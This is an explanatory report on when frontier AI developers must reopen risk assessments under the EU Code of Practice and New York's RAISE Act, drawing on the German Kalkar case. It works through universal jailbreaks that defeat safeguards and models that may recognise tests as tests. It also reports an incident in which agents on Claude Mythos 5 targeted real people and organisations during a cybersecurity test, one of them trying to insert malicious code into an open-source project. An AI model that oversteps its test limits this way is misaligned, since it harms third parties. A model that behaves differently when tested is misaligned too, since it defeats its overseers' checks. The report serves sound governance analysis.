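# When new outside research or a changed state of the art obliges frontier AI developers to reassess risk

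## How risk conclusions about frontier models are reached and why they go out of date

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, among them Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Laws often define them by the amount of computation used in training, for example more than 10^26 operations. Before releasing such a model, the developer tests whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, or could cause it without anyone's direction. The developer then records its risk conclusion, a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable, together with its reasons. It usually bases this conclusion on a framework, its published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks across all its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), an early framework, had reached version 3.3 by May 2026.

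A developer bases a risk conclusion on what it knows at the time. Afterwards, outsiders may find a way around the model's protections, independent testers may draw stronger capabilities from the model than the developer did, and investigators may report how criminals are using it. Testing methods also improve. In a reassessment, the developer checks whether the reasons for its conclusion still hold, and it may well leave the conclusion unchanged. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and New York's RAISE Act both oblige developers to reassess in some circumstances, but whether new information creates that obligation depends partly on which of the developer's reasons it affects.

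### What a risk conclusion rests on

Every risk conclusion starts from a threat scenario, in which a person or group with certain resources tries to do a certain kind of damage and the model helps at certain steps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes four such scenarios, covering known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI models inside organisations that rely on them, and research automated enough to upset the balance of power. For each, the company describes the threat, then what its models can do, then its protective measures, and finally rates the risk in words. The ratings ranged from "very low" for automated research to low "but with substantial uncertainty" for novel weapons.

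The capability part compares a measurement with a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model passes the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It passes the higher one if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had passed the lower threshold but not the higher one.

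Next, the developer estimates how well its safeguards would hold against people trying to defeat them. Safeguards are measures that stop or limit harmful use, such as training a model to refuse or filtering requests and answers. Finally, the developer adds a safety margin in case the other estimates are wrong. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider margin in cybersecurity, even though this meant its filters would keep blocking some harmless requests. Three weeks later, the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) described a "temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks" while the company worked on reducing false alarms.

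These parts fit together in different ways. Engineers in aerospace, nuclear power and the car industry have long written safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, notes that leading AI developers have adopted the idea in their own policies. The simplest version for AI is the "inability argument", which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches. It holds that a model poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried, and the evidence is a set of tests showing that the model stays below certain capability limits. This argument does not need safeguards, but once a model passes the limit, the conclusion depends on them. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable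 is open to everyone because it has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

Arguments about misalignment, meaning that a model acts on goals its developer did not intend, are longer and depend less on any single score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight numbered claims on the subject, including that unknown, severe misalignment pervading a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Four of the other claims support that one, drawing on earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the actual training process and tests of the finished models. The report also lists limitations: the models might have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, their behaviour might change suddenly with scale, and they might recognise tests as tests more often than the company thinks. A finding that any of these is true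 ought to reopen the conclusion.

### One conclusion, four ways to undermine it

In a hypothetical case, a developer worries about a lone biology graduate who wants to make a known pathogen. Its advisers think a model would become dangerous in this person's hands if it scored 50% on a test of hazardous laboratory skills. With its filters switched off, the new model scores 20%, which leaves a margin of 30 percentage points. In the developer's own trials, the filters also stop 95 of every 100 hazardous requests. The developer concludes that the risk is acceptable and releases the model.

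Then somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets the model to help with many of the requests its safeguards should block. With it, the filters stop only 10 requests in 100. One premise no longer holds, but the conclusion may still be right, since the score without filters is still 20%. Suppose instead that the model had scored 60% and the developer had released it only because of the filters. The same jailbreak would then remove the main reason for the release. The severity of a jailbreak therefore depends partly on how much the developer's conclusion relied on the safeguards it defeats.

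A third-party evaluation, a test by people independent of the developer, can change the measured capability. An outside team gives the model a search engine and specialist software, and it scores 45%. That is still below the threshold, but the margin has shrunk from 30 points to 5. The remaining 5 points are enough if the developer meant the margin to cover only this kind of improvement by users, but they leave little room for errors in the test if it was meant to cover those too.

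Threat-intelligence reports, published by investigators who follow real attackers, bear on the scenario and can overturn the conclusion without any new fact about the model. Suppose one describes trained microbiologists who need help with a single missing step, and nobody has found a fault in the score or the filters. The advisers set the 50% threshold with a lone graduate in mind, but for a trained team, a model scoring 15% might already be enough help.

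Better test methods work differently from these three kinds of outside evidence, because they can discredit a measurement before anyone has retested the model. The technical work of bringing out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and one of its simplest forms is to let the model try several times and keep the best answer. If the model has a 20% chance of solving each task at every attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − 0.8^N. That comes to 49% for three attempts and 59% for four, which is over the threshold. If instead the model always solves one task in five and never solves the rest, repetition adds nothing. Both models score 20% on a single try. (An attacker would also need some way of recognising the good answer, which in a laboratory may be the hard part.)

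Anthropic disclosed a mistake of this kind in October 2024. Some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N sampling (the method just described) and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning first. It also found that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold "scaling buffer" its policy called for, and that no available technique could predict such a buffer with confidence. The company judged the resulting risk minimal in both cases. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research had become increasingly difficult and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. New evidence could overturn a conclusion of that kind more easily than one based on a score of 20 against a threshold of 50.

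Real evidence about risk is seldom clear-cut. Anthropic's September threat-intelligence report (2026) described misuse that the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, from cyber operations to biological misuse. None of it involved the strongest Claude models, except for one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). The report is good evidence of what attackers attempt, but only indirect evidence of what they could do with a better model. Governments also supply evidence. When Anthropic explained the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5, it relied on the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment as evidence that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

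Outsiders can also challenge the reasoning behind a risk conclusion. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report twice, first as it had received the text and then with the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Sometimes a premise fails for reasons no outsider could have discovered. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August 2026 that the contractor chats had gone unfiltered for eleven months. Measurements of a filter's performance, however accurate, don't apply to conversations that never pass through it.

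On 4 August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute revealed that agents running on Claude Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. One agent had reportedly tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Ten days later, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It had disclosed incidents of its own in July, so the change cannot be attributed to the British finding alone.

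### When does new knowledge count?

If a research group publishes a better way to elicit hazardous skills, but no other developer uses it yet, whether the old 20% figure still stands depends on the standard set by the law. Lawyers faced this problem long before AI.

In December 1972 German authorities granted a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a licence required every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A higher administrative court thought that parliament was obliged to give the public more concrete criteria. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court disagreed in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) and upheld the Act. It also distinguished three standards that a legislature can choose from.

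The least demanding standard refers to generally recognised technical rules. An agency or court then only has to find out what most practitioners think, which is comparatively easy, but their views lag behind the technology. A law can instead refer to the state of the art, which does not depend on general recognition or on confirmation in practice. This makes it harder for officials and judges to establish the facts. The Atomic Energy Act went further and referred to the state of science and technology. Schmitz explains in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of ‘State of the Art’* that this highest standard includes the latest scientific knowledge even where nobody can yet put it into practice.

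Schmitz describes how a protective measure begins as scientific knowledge, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, turns into accepted practice as recognition spreads, and eventually goes out of date. The new elicitation method would follow the same path. Under the highest standard, it would count against the developer's 20% almost as soon as it was published. Under the middle standard, it would count once usable tools existed, and under the lowest, only when most developers had adopted it, which could be years later. The choice of standard therefore largely determines when a risk conclusion goes out of date.

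The two lower rungs are easy to confuse. Schmitz points out that trade associations have an interest in getting regulators to approve what their members already regard as best practice, which may fall short of the state of the art. The EU Code of Practice likewise places the state of the art beyond best practice. Even a regulator can move towards the lowest rung. Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI, suggests determining the state of the art from existing standards or from models "successfully tested in practice". That is sensible advice for a hospital's IT department, but it brings back some of the practical confirmation that the court had said this standard did not require.

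The court accepted such loose wording in a law about nuclear reactors because it thought fixed rules would protect people less. As science advanced, a rule that fixed the safety standard of 1978 would have become a step backwards. Open wording gave what the judges called "dynamic protection" of fundamental rights. They acknowledged that Parliament had left administrators and, in a dispute, judges with the difficult task of deciding what the words required, and that citizens had to tolerate some legal uncertainty.

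The court also held that a licence could be lawful even if nobody could exclude an accident with absolute certainty. The more serious the possible harm, the lower its probability had to be. *Constitution and Laws*, a page by the German environment ministry (BMUV), describes the test as whether science and technology can "practically" rule the harm out. The remaining risk reflects the limits of human knowledge.

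The argument for open wording has limits. In its later decision on climate law, the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that fixed rules can harm fundamental rights in fields where knowledge keeps changing, but held that this did not excuse the legislature from legislating. The legislature had to make further developments possible, and keeping pace with them would not achieve that. Frontier AI seems closer to the reactor case than to the climate case in this respect, because the knowledge is plainly changing, but someone still has to decide what the open wording requires at a given time.

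### To look, to reconsider, to change, to tell

Keeping a risk assessment up to date involves at least four separate duties, and a law may impose some of them without the others. The example is again the invented developer, on the morning after a researcher has posted the jailbreak on a little-read blog.

Whether anyone at the company had to be reading that blog depends on whether developers have a duty to look for new information. Without one, a developer can stay within the law by not knowing much. The judges in Kalkar held that all organs of the state must make every effort to recognise possible dangers in time. Schmitz derives a similar duty for companies from European data protection law, reasoning that they must monitor the state of the art constantly because the law requires them to take account of it both when they choose how to process data and while they process it. In its February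 report, Anthropic listed continuous monitoring for new universal jailbreaks among its plans.

Once the developer knows, it may have to reconsider its conclusion by going back to the premises. Blocking 10 requests in 100 may be enough for a model that scores 20%, but the developer has to check. The Kalkar decision placed this duty on the legislature, which might have to re-examine its original choice if unforeseen developments called it into question.

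A developer can change its safeguards without reassessing the risk. Engineers may patch the filter by the afternoon while nobody asks whether the 95% estimate was far too optimistic from the start. Reassessment also doesn't always lead to broad changes. In August 2026 Anthropic reassessed misalignment risk and gave it a worse rating but, as Axios reported, did not broadly slow development. The Kalkar court expected the executive to assess safety measures and adjust them constantly, because it was better placed to do so than parliament.

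All these duties fell on the state, and the passage contains no duty to tell a regulator. Companies can also have a duty to consider the state of the art without a duty to report. According to TeleTrusT (2023), Germany's IT security association, German IT security law required operators of critical infrastructure to keep their security at the state of the art and to report certain incidents to the BSI. Providers of online services had to consider the state of the art when choosing protective measures, but did not have to report incidents. Publishing a risk report does not necessarily meet all of a company's regulatory duties either. Anthropic cautioned that its February report did not comprehensively address regulatory requirements, and said it would use separate documents where those requirements went further. OpenAI has written such a document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to cover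 both California's law on frontier AI and the EU's AI Act.

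## When the EU Code of Practice requires a risk assessment to be reopened

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". These risks are specific to the most advanced models, can spread at scale as other companies build on a model, and could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers must also evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including by attacking them to find weaknesses. The text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page sets no date for a second assessment and lists no events that would make the first one obsolete.

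The EU deliberately kept the Act general and left the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. The European think tank interface explains that rules that are too specific can become obsolete before they take effect, while rules that are too vague leave companies unsure how to comply. The Code's official text, dated 10 July 2025, is on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few developers whose models carry systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments for these developers.

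In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, which the Commission expects to give them less paperwork and more legal certainty. However, the Safety and Security chapter says that adherence isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. Only a European harmonised standard would create a legal presumption of conformity, and Article 55 lets developers rely on the Code only until such a standard exists.

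Developers who don't sign the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. In a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the chapter's chairs call it one way of complying with the Act. It is still likely to influence how the Commission judges the alternatives, because the Code informs the Commission's assessment of non-signatories, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. As a non-signatory, Meta can choose its own way of keeping assessments up to date, but it would probably have to show that its method works about as well as the Code's.

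### The wording of the trigger

A signatory must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, by the time it releases a model in the EU. The report contains the developer's conclusion about the model's risk, a detailed justification and an account of the safety margin. Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification "has been materially undermined".

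Reasonable grounds require less than proof, and they don't depend on what the company's managers believe. If the managers have read a credible paper that would worry a sensible engineer, the company has reasonable grounds even if they remain unconvinced. A paper that nobody at the company has seen doesn't give it reasonable grounds.

The test concerns the justification for the conclusion, which can fail even if the conclusion is still true. If the hypothetical developer's report relied on its filters, a universal jailbreak would meet the test even if nobody had yet misused the model.

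"Materially" is harder to pin down. The word occurs six times in the main sentence and its examples, and the glossary doesn't define it. A sensible reading is that a change is material if it could have altered the decision to release the model, or the margin on which that decision relied. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of sufficient grounds:

1. A condition has come about that the developer had listed in the report as one under which its justification would fail.
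2. The model's capabilities, propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) or affordances (what its set-up allows it to do, such as using tools) have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training or more computing power per answer.
3. People's use of the model, or the way companies build it into other systems, has changed or will change materially.
4. Serious incidents or near misses have involved the model or a similar model.
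5. Developments have materially undermined the external validity of the evaluations, materially improved the state of the art in evaluation methods, or suggested for other reasons that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

The examples on listed conditions and on incidents omit the word "materially", so a developer that has named a condition in advance would struggle to argue later that it was too minor to matter. An incident involving a competitor's model can also oblige a developer to revisit its own report, if the two models are similar. A "similar model" is one that the developer assumes, from public or private information, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances.

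The list in Measure 7.6 oddly omits weakened safeguards, although Measure 1.3, which covers a developer's framework for all its models, includes safeguards that have become materially less effective. For a jailbreak to trigger reassessment under Measure 7.6, it has to meet a condition the developer listed, count as one of the "other reasons" for thinking the assessment inaccurate, or fall under the general wording of the main sentence. The omission probably makes little difference because the list contains only examples, but a developer looking for a narrow reading might well rely on it.

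### Why a better test can reopen an old result

The example on evaluation methods matters most for outside research, because it can apply when the model, its users and its safeguards are all unchanged. The glossary describes external validity as what lets test results serve as a proxy for behaviour outside the test. Suppose the invented developer's test of laboratory skills consists of multiple-choice questions, and a study finds that models' scores on such questions poorly predict how much the models help a novice with laboratory work. The invented model's 20% score is still correct, but it no longer supports the conclusion.

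A software bug that made the model fail tasks it could otherwise do would be a fault of internal validity, the accuracy of a result within the test itself. Measure 7.6 doesn't mention internal validity, but it would still cover the bug because its example ends with a general phrase about other reasons for thinking the assessment materially inaccurate.

The effect of an improvement in the state of the art is less clear, but the text better fits a narrow reading, in which the improvement has to bear on the justification for the model in question. The main sentence concerns one model's justification, and the phrase "for other reasons" implies that better methods matter because they, too, suggest an inaccurate assessment. On this reading, a conclusion about pathogens would not be reopened by a better test of persuasion, or by a technique that produced the same 20% at half the cost. On a literal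 reading, any material improvement in evaluation methods would be sufficient grounds, whatever it might reveal about a given model, and every important new technique would reopen the reports of all signatories.

Even under the narrower reading, a developer should have to reopen its risk assessment if it has good reason to expect that a new method would give a materially different result. A developer can't know what the method would show about its model until it has tried it, so requiring a bad result first would make the example pointless.

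EU lawyers have standard tools for choosing between such readings. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) uses them to interpret another part of the Code, on who within a company is responsible for managing risk. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose, as well as two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile*, under which a rule should have practical effect. For Measure 7.6, proportionality counts against making developers rerun every test whenever a preprint appears, and *effet utile* counts against letting them wait for certainty. Samwald and colleagues also call for an interpretation guided by the purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, which they consider particularly important because AI is developing quickly.

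### Whether ignorance is an excuse

The time for updating a Model Report starts when the developer "becomes aware" of the grounds for an update, so a company could delay the deadline by not reading new research. Measure 3.5 largely prevents this by requiring signatories to monitor a model from its release until its retirement, partly to find out whether the report needs an update. The suggested methods include bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels, public leaderboards, watching software repositories and social media, and supporting academics who study the model. A company that misses a well-known finding because it never looked has probably broken the monitoring rule, even if it hasn't broken the update rule.

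The monitoring requirement still leaves a gap for research on methods in general. Developers must gather information about "the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and the suggested methods don't include literature reviews. Measure 3.1 lists those, along with web searches, expert interviews and forecasts, as ways to gather information that isn't tied to a particular model, but that work is a step in the full risk analysis. A developer who read the Code literally could therefore search the literature thoroughly before release and not look again until something else reopened the assessment.

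This is a weak defence because the monitoring is meant to show whether an update is necessary. If better evaluation methods are grounds for an update, monitoring that ignores them can't do that. Measure 9.1 also requires signatories to review research papers, media reports and incident databases for serious incidents, so somebody at the company should be reading new papers anyway. The monitoring only has to be "appropriate", which Samwald and colleagues define by what the purpose requires, so a company doesn't have to find every post on a little-read blog.

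A developer will find it hardest to claim it didn't know about a finding when the finding comes from an evaluator it gave access to. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to their most capable released versions, including the models' written reasoning where it exists, and to the corresponding versions with the fewest safeguards. Models are exempt if they count as similarly safe as, or safer than, one the developer has already assessed. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure procedure and certain other rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. It also may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. The date it learned of the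 findings is also the date it became aware of the grounds for reassessment, although Measure 7.6 doesn't require it to finish an update before the evaluators publish.

### What the developer has to redo, and how soon

Measure 7.6 concerns updating a report, but Measure 1.2 connects it to a full reassessment, so adding a paragraph to the old report is not enough. The developer must identify the systemic risks again, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the process.

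The developer also assesses risk continuously in a lighter way. It runs simpler tests, often automated, at trigger points that it has chosen and justified in its framework, such as a certain amount of elapsed time, training compute or user access. It combines the results with those of its monitoring and with information about serious incidents, then decides whether to look more closely or begin the full risk assessment. It can therefore check a doubtful finding before repeating the full assessment.

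Even in the full process, developers "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate" to the risks, as Samwald and colleagues accept in a recital on proportionality. A new test of laboratory skills would not normally require developers to redo the cybersecurity analysis. A general elicitation method could affect much more of the assessment, since it might change the measured capabilities behind all four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

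If a new technique shows that a developer's standard way of testing all its models is out of date, the fault is in the developer's framework, and correcting one report won't fix it. Measure 1.3 then requires a Framework assessment, in which the developer examines whether its processes suit the risks, now and over the next 12 months, and whether it has been following those processes. The developer must then update the framework without undue delay and keep it at least at the state of the art.

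| Situation | What the developer must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| It has reasonable grounds to think the justification is materially weaker | Carry out a full reassessment and update the Model Report | "A reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware |
| It plans a change to the model that calls for an update | Carry out a full reassessment and update the Model Report | Before the change reaches the market |
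| The model is among its most capable on the market | Give the AI Office an updated Model Report | At least every six months, with three exceptions |
| It has reasonable grounds to doubt its framework, or its own adherence to it | Carry out a Framework assessment | When the grounds arise, and otherwise every 12 months |
| It has approved an updated Model Report | Give the AI Office access | Five business days, with a possible delay of up to 15 |

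The most important time limit, the one for updating the Model Report, is the vaguest. Other limits are precise. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, for example, and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Other parts of the chapter offer some guidance on how long an update can take. An appendix describes at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, so a reassessment with new tests can reasonably take more than a month. The six-monthly cycle suggests that half a year is too long for a leading model when the developer already has grounds for concern. Between those limits, the time allowed should probably depend on how severe the possible harm is. Measure 7.6 doesn't itself require the developer to restrict the model in the meantime, but Measure 1.2 requires it to keep adjusting its safeguards in response to what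 the monitoring finds.

The developer has five business days to inform the AI Office after the update receives the approvals that the company's own rules require, so slow internal approval also delays the regulator's copy. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can take up to 15 more business days, provided it immediately supplies an interim report with the justification.

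The six-monthly update will not always catch what the monitoring has missed, because a developer may skip it in three cases. The first is that the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report. The second is that the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month, and the third is that the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. A better test method reveals more about a model without changing it, so on an ordinary reading the first of these exceptions covers an unchanged model with an outdated test result. The glossary defines elicitation as work to "systematically enhance a model's capabilities", which could mean that better elicitation does change them, but that reading seems strained. The exceptions apply only to the periodic update, so a developer must still make an update if there are grounds for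 one under Measure 7.6.

A new finding about one model can reopen the risk assessment of another. A developer may skip parts of the assessment for a model that poses no materially greater risk than a "safe reference model", typically one that has been through the full process. If a new finding means the reference model no longer qualifies, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts it skipped.

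### What counts as the state of the art

Samwald and colleagues define best practice as the methods that developers of models with systemic risk accept at a given time as the best for assessing and mitigating that risk. They define the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether the developer achieves this through best practice, the state of the art or something even more innovative.

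The Code requires monitoring and safety margins to be appropriate, and evaluations, elicitation and risk modelling to be at least state of the art. Developers therefore have more freedom over how widely they look for new evidence than over how well they test. According to the chapter's first recital, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. This exception gives some relief for models of little concern.

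A developer therefore can't excuse an old elicitation method on the grounds that its competitors use it too. Acceptance among developers makes a method best practice, but the Code requires more than that for evaluations. Its definition of "state of the art" refers to the forefront of research, which puts it close to the highest of the three German standards from the Kalkar case. Under that standard, the latest science counts even before anyone can apply it.

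The definition doesn't settle who decides when a method has reached the forefront. In the Oxford memo *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to identify state-of-the-art measures, how to resolve competing claims, or when new evidence should change what regulators expect. They argue that scientific debate among scholars, civil society and independent experts should establish the state of the art, and that developers' practice alone cannot. They propose three criteria drawn from EU legal precedent. A measure should be available, meaning technically feasible, its effectiveness should be proportionate to its burden, and independent experts should be able to verify the claims made for it.

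The Future Society, a nonprofit that co-wrote the memo, writes in its summary, *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), that anyone can advance the forefront if their claims are robust, for example through peer review, independent reproduction or structured expert judgement. Partial disclosure may be enough where full publication would be dangerous, which matters for methods of getting a model to reveal knowledge about weapons. Where risks are uncertain or elevated, the precautionary principle can justify more demanding and costly measures.

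Requiring that a method be available lowers the standard from the top German level towards the middle one, since a method that nobody can yet use would not qualify. That seems right for a rule that companies have to follow. The memo also proposes that the AI Office assess candidate methods, with help from its Scientific Panel of independent experts, and keep a register of those that qualify. These recommendations come from outside researchers and have no legal force. A register would settle many disputes, but it could also encourage developers to wait for an official entry, even though the time allowed under Measure 7.6 starts when they become aware of the grounds.

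A single paper that no one has reproduced probably doesn't materially improve the state of the art in evaluation methods, but if it is careful and its result is large, it may still be one of the "other reasons" for suspecting that an assessment is inaccurate.

### A gain of 25 points on a similar model

Suppose a university group publishes an elicitation method that raises the score of a competitor's model on the same laboratory-skills test by 25 percentage points. Nobody has tried the method on the developer's model, which scored 20% against a threshold of 50%. The developer must decide whether it has to reopen its risk assessment.

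The developer should first consider how similar the two models are. If they score similarly on other tests and use similar tools, the developer has good reason to expect much of the gain to carry over, and its best estimate for its own model becomes 45%. If the other model is much larger or was trained quite differently, the paper is weaker evidence.

The developer's justification could be materially weaker even though 45% is still below 50%. Its report relied on a margin of 30 points, and the Code requires the safety margin to account for several uncertainties, including inadequate elicitation, later improvements in the model's capabilities and the failure of safeguards. If the developer had set aside 10 points for inadequate elicitation and 20 for everything else, a gain of 25 would far exceed what it had allowed for, and the justification would be materially weaker. If it had reserved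 all 30 points for better elicitation, its reasoning on that point would still hold, though the AI Office might ask why it had left no room for the other uncertainties.

The gain might also be larger on the developer's own model. As a rough illustration, suppose that the gain follows a normal distribution with a mean of 25 points and a standard deviation of 10. The model would reach the threshold if the gain were at least 30 points, which is half a standard deviation above the mean. There would therefore be about a 31% chance that the model had no margin, even if the developer's report had described the margin as comfortable.

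On these facts, the duty probably arises. The least demanding first step is to apply the published method to the developer's own model. If the score rises only to 22%, the grounds for concern largely disappear, and the developer can record the result and stop. If it rises to 45%, the developer must carry out a full reassessment, which may still find the risk acceptable. But Measure 4.2 also applies when a developer can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable, and a remaining margin of 5 points may be too small when the method from a single paper has just reduced it by 25.

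The relevance of a new method also depends on the threat scenario. If the method requires retraining the model, but the lone biology graduate in the scenario can reach the model only through an online service, the results may be a poor guide to what the graduate could achieve. The developer still can't leave the method out of its evaluations, because the Code requires elicitation that is state of the art and at least matches the abilities of the relevant attackers. The developer can use the higher score from the new method as its measurement and explain in its risk estimate why the graduate is unlikely to reproduce that score.

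Many new methods would not require the developer to reopen its assessment. One that raised a similar model's score by 3 points would fall within almost any sensible margin. A gain of 25 points in writing software would be weak evidence of a gain in laboratory skills, unless the same technique was likely to work there too. If other researchers had tried and failed to reproduce the result, the developer could reasonably wait for better evidence.

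### Who decides what is material

The developer makes the first judgement, largely by its own criteria. It defines the levels of risk, chooses the safety margin and lists the conditions under which its justification would fail. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that compliance still depends partly on developers' own criteria, and that nobody compels them to disclose choices such as when to stop testing as decisions. That second claim is somewhat overstated for signatories. Their Model Reports must describe how they decided to proceed, and Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of key decisions, and of their reasons for relying on a particular method, in case the AI Office asks.

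A decision to leave an assessment closed is much harder to see. Measure 7.6 does not require a developer to tell the AI Office when it has read a paper and judged it immaterial, and the developer need not gather its records of key decisions in one place until the Office requests them. GovAI likewise finds limited visibility into how developers monitor and respond to new findings on biological risk, before and after release. The Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

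Outside researchers know even less, because the full list of failure conditions is in the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary with sensitive details removed. A group that publishes a new elicitation method may therefore be unable to tell whether it has met one of a developer's conditions.

Wording those conditions precisely could prevent much of the argument about materiality. If the hypothetical developer had written that its justification would fail once a published method raised a similar model's score by more than 10 points, the new paper would plainly oblige it to reassess. A condition such as "significant new evidence about capabilities" would leave materiality open to dispute. Samwald and colleagues require the risk levels to be measurable, but the failure conditions only have to be reasonably foreseeable.

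## New York's RAISE Act and the update triggers developers write for themselves

From 1 January 2027, New York's law on frontier models, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, will require large developers to publish a framework and to describe in it "any criteria that trigger updates". The developers choose the criteria, and the Act has no counterpart to Measure 7.6. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue it for a penalty.

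The Act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. Most of its duties fall on a "large frontier developer", one that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The Act is about "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. To count, the harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

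### Two versions of the Act

The legislature passed the original bill in June 2025, and BillTrack50 records the governor's approval memo on 19 December. The bill's final print, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required developers to review their safety protocols every year, accounting for changes in their models' capabilities and in "industry best practices", and to modify the protocols if necessary.

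That wording never took effect. In March 2026 New York enacted a chapter amendment, a follow-up law that changes one the governor has just signed. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), repealed and replaced the whole article. Some summaries still describe the old text. For example, Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists a duty to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, but the amendment removed that duty. The wording that will apply is codified in section 1421 of N.Y. General Business Law, *Transparency requirements*.

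| Subject | 2025 text, now repealed | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly review | Must account for changed capabilities and "industry best practices" | Must take place, but the text lists nothing it has to consider |
| Release | No deployment that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Include critical failures of controls that show an increased risk | Mostly limited to actual death, injury or catastrophic harm |
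| Misleading statements | Covers omissions, but only if the developer acts knowingly | Doesn't mention omissions or knowledge, and excepts reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders | Available to the attorney general | Not mentioned |

The change to the yearly review matters less than it seems, because both versions require the developer to review its general policy and neither requires it to reopen its conclusion about a particular model. But the old text did specify two things the review had to take into account.

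Removing the ban on unreasonable risk made a bigger difference. The 2025 text defined deploying a model as using it or making it available to others, so the ban arguably applied for as long as the model stayed on the market. If a new paper showed that a model's filters no longer worked, the developer would in effect have had to reassess the model's risk to determine whether keeping it available had become unlawful. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. The amendment met that objection by dropping the standard, which left much of the discretion to developers.

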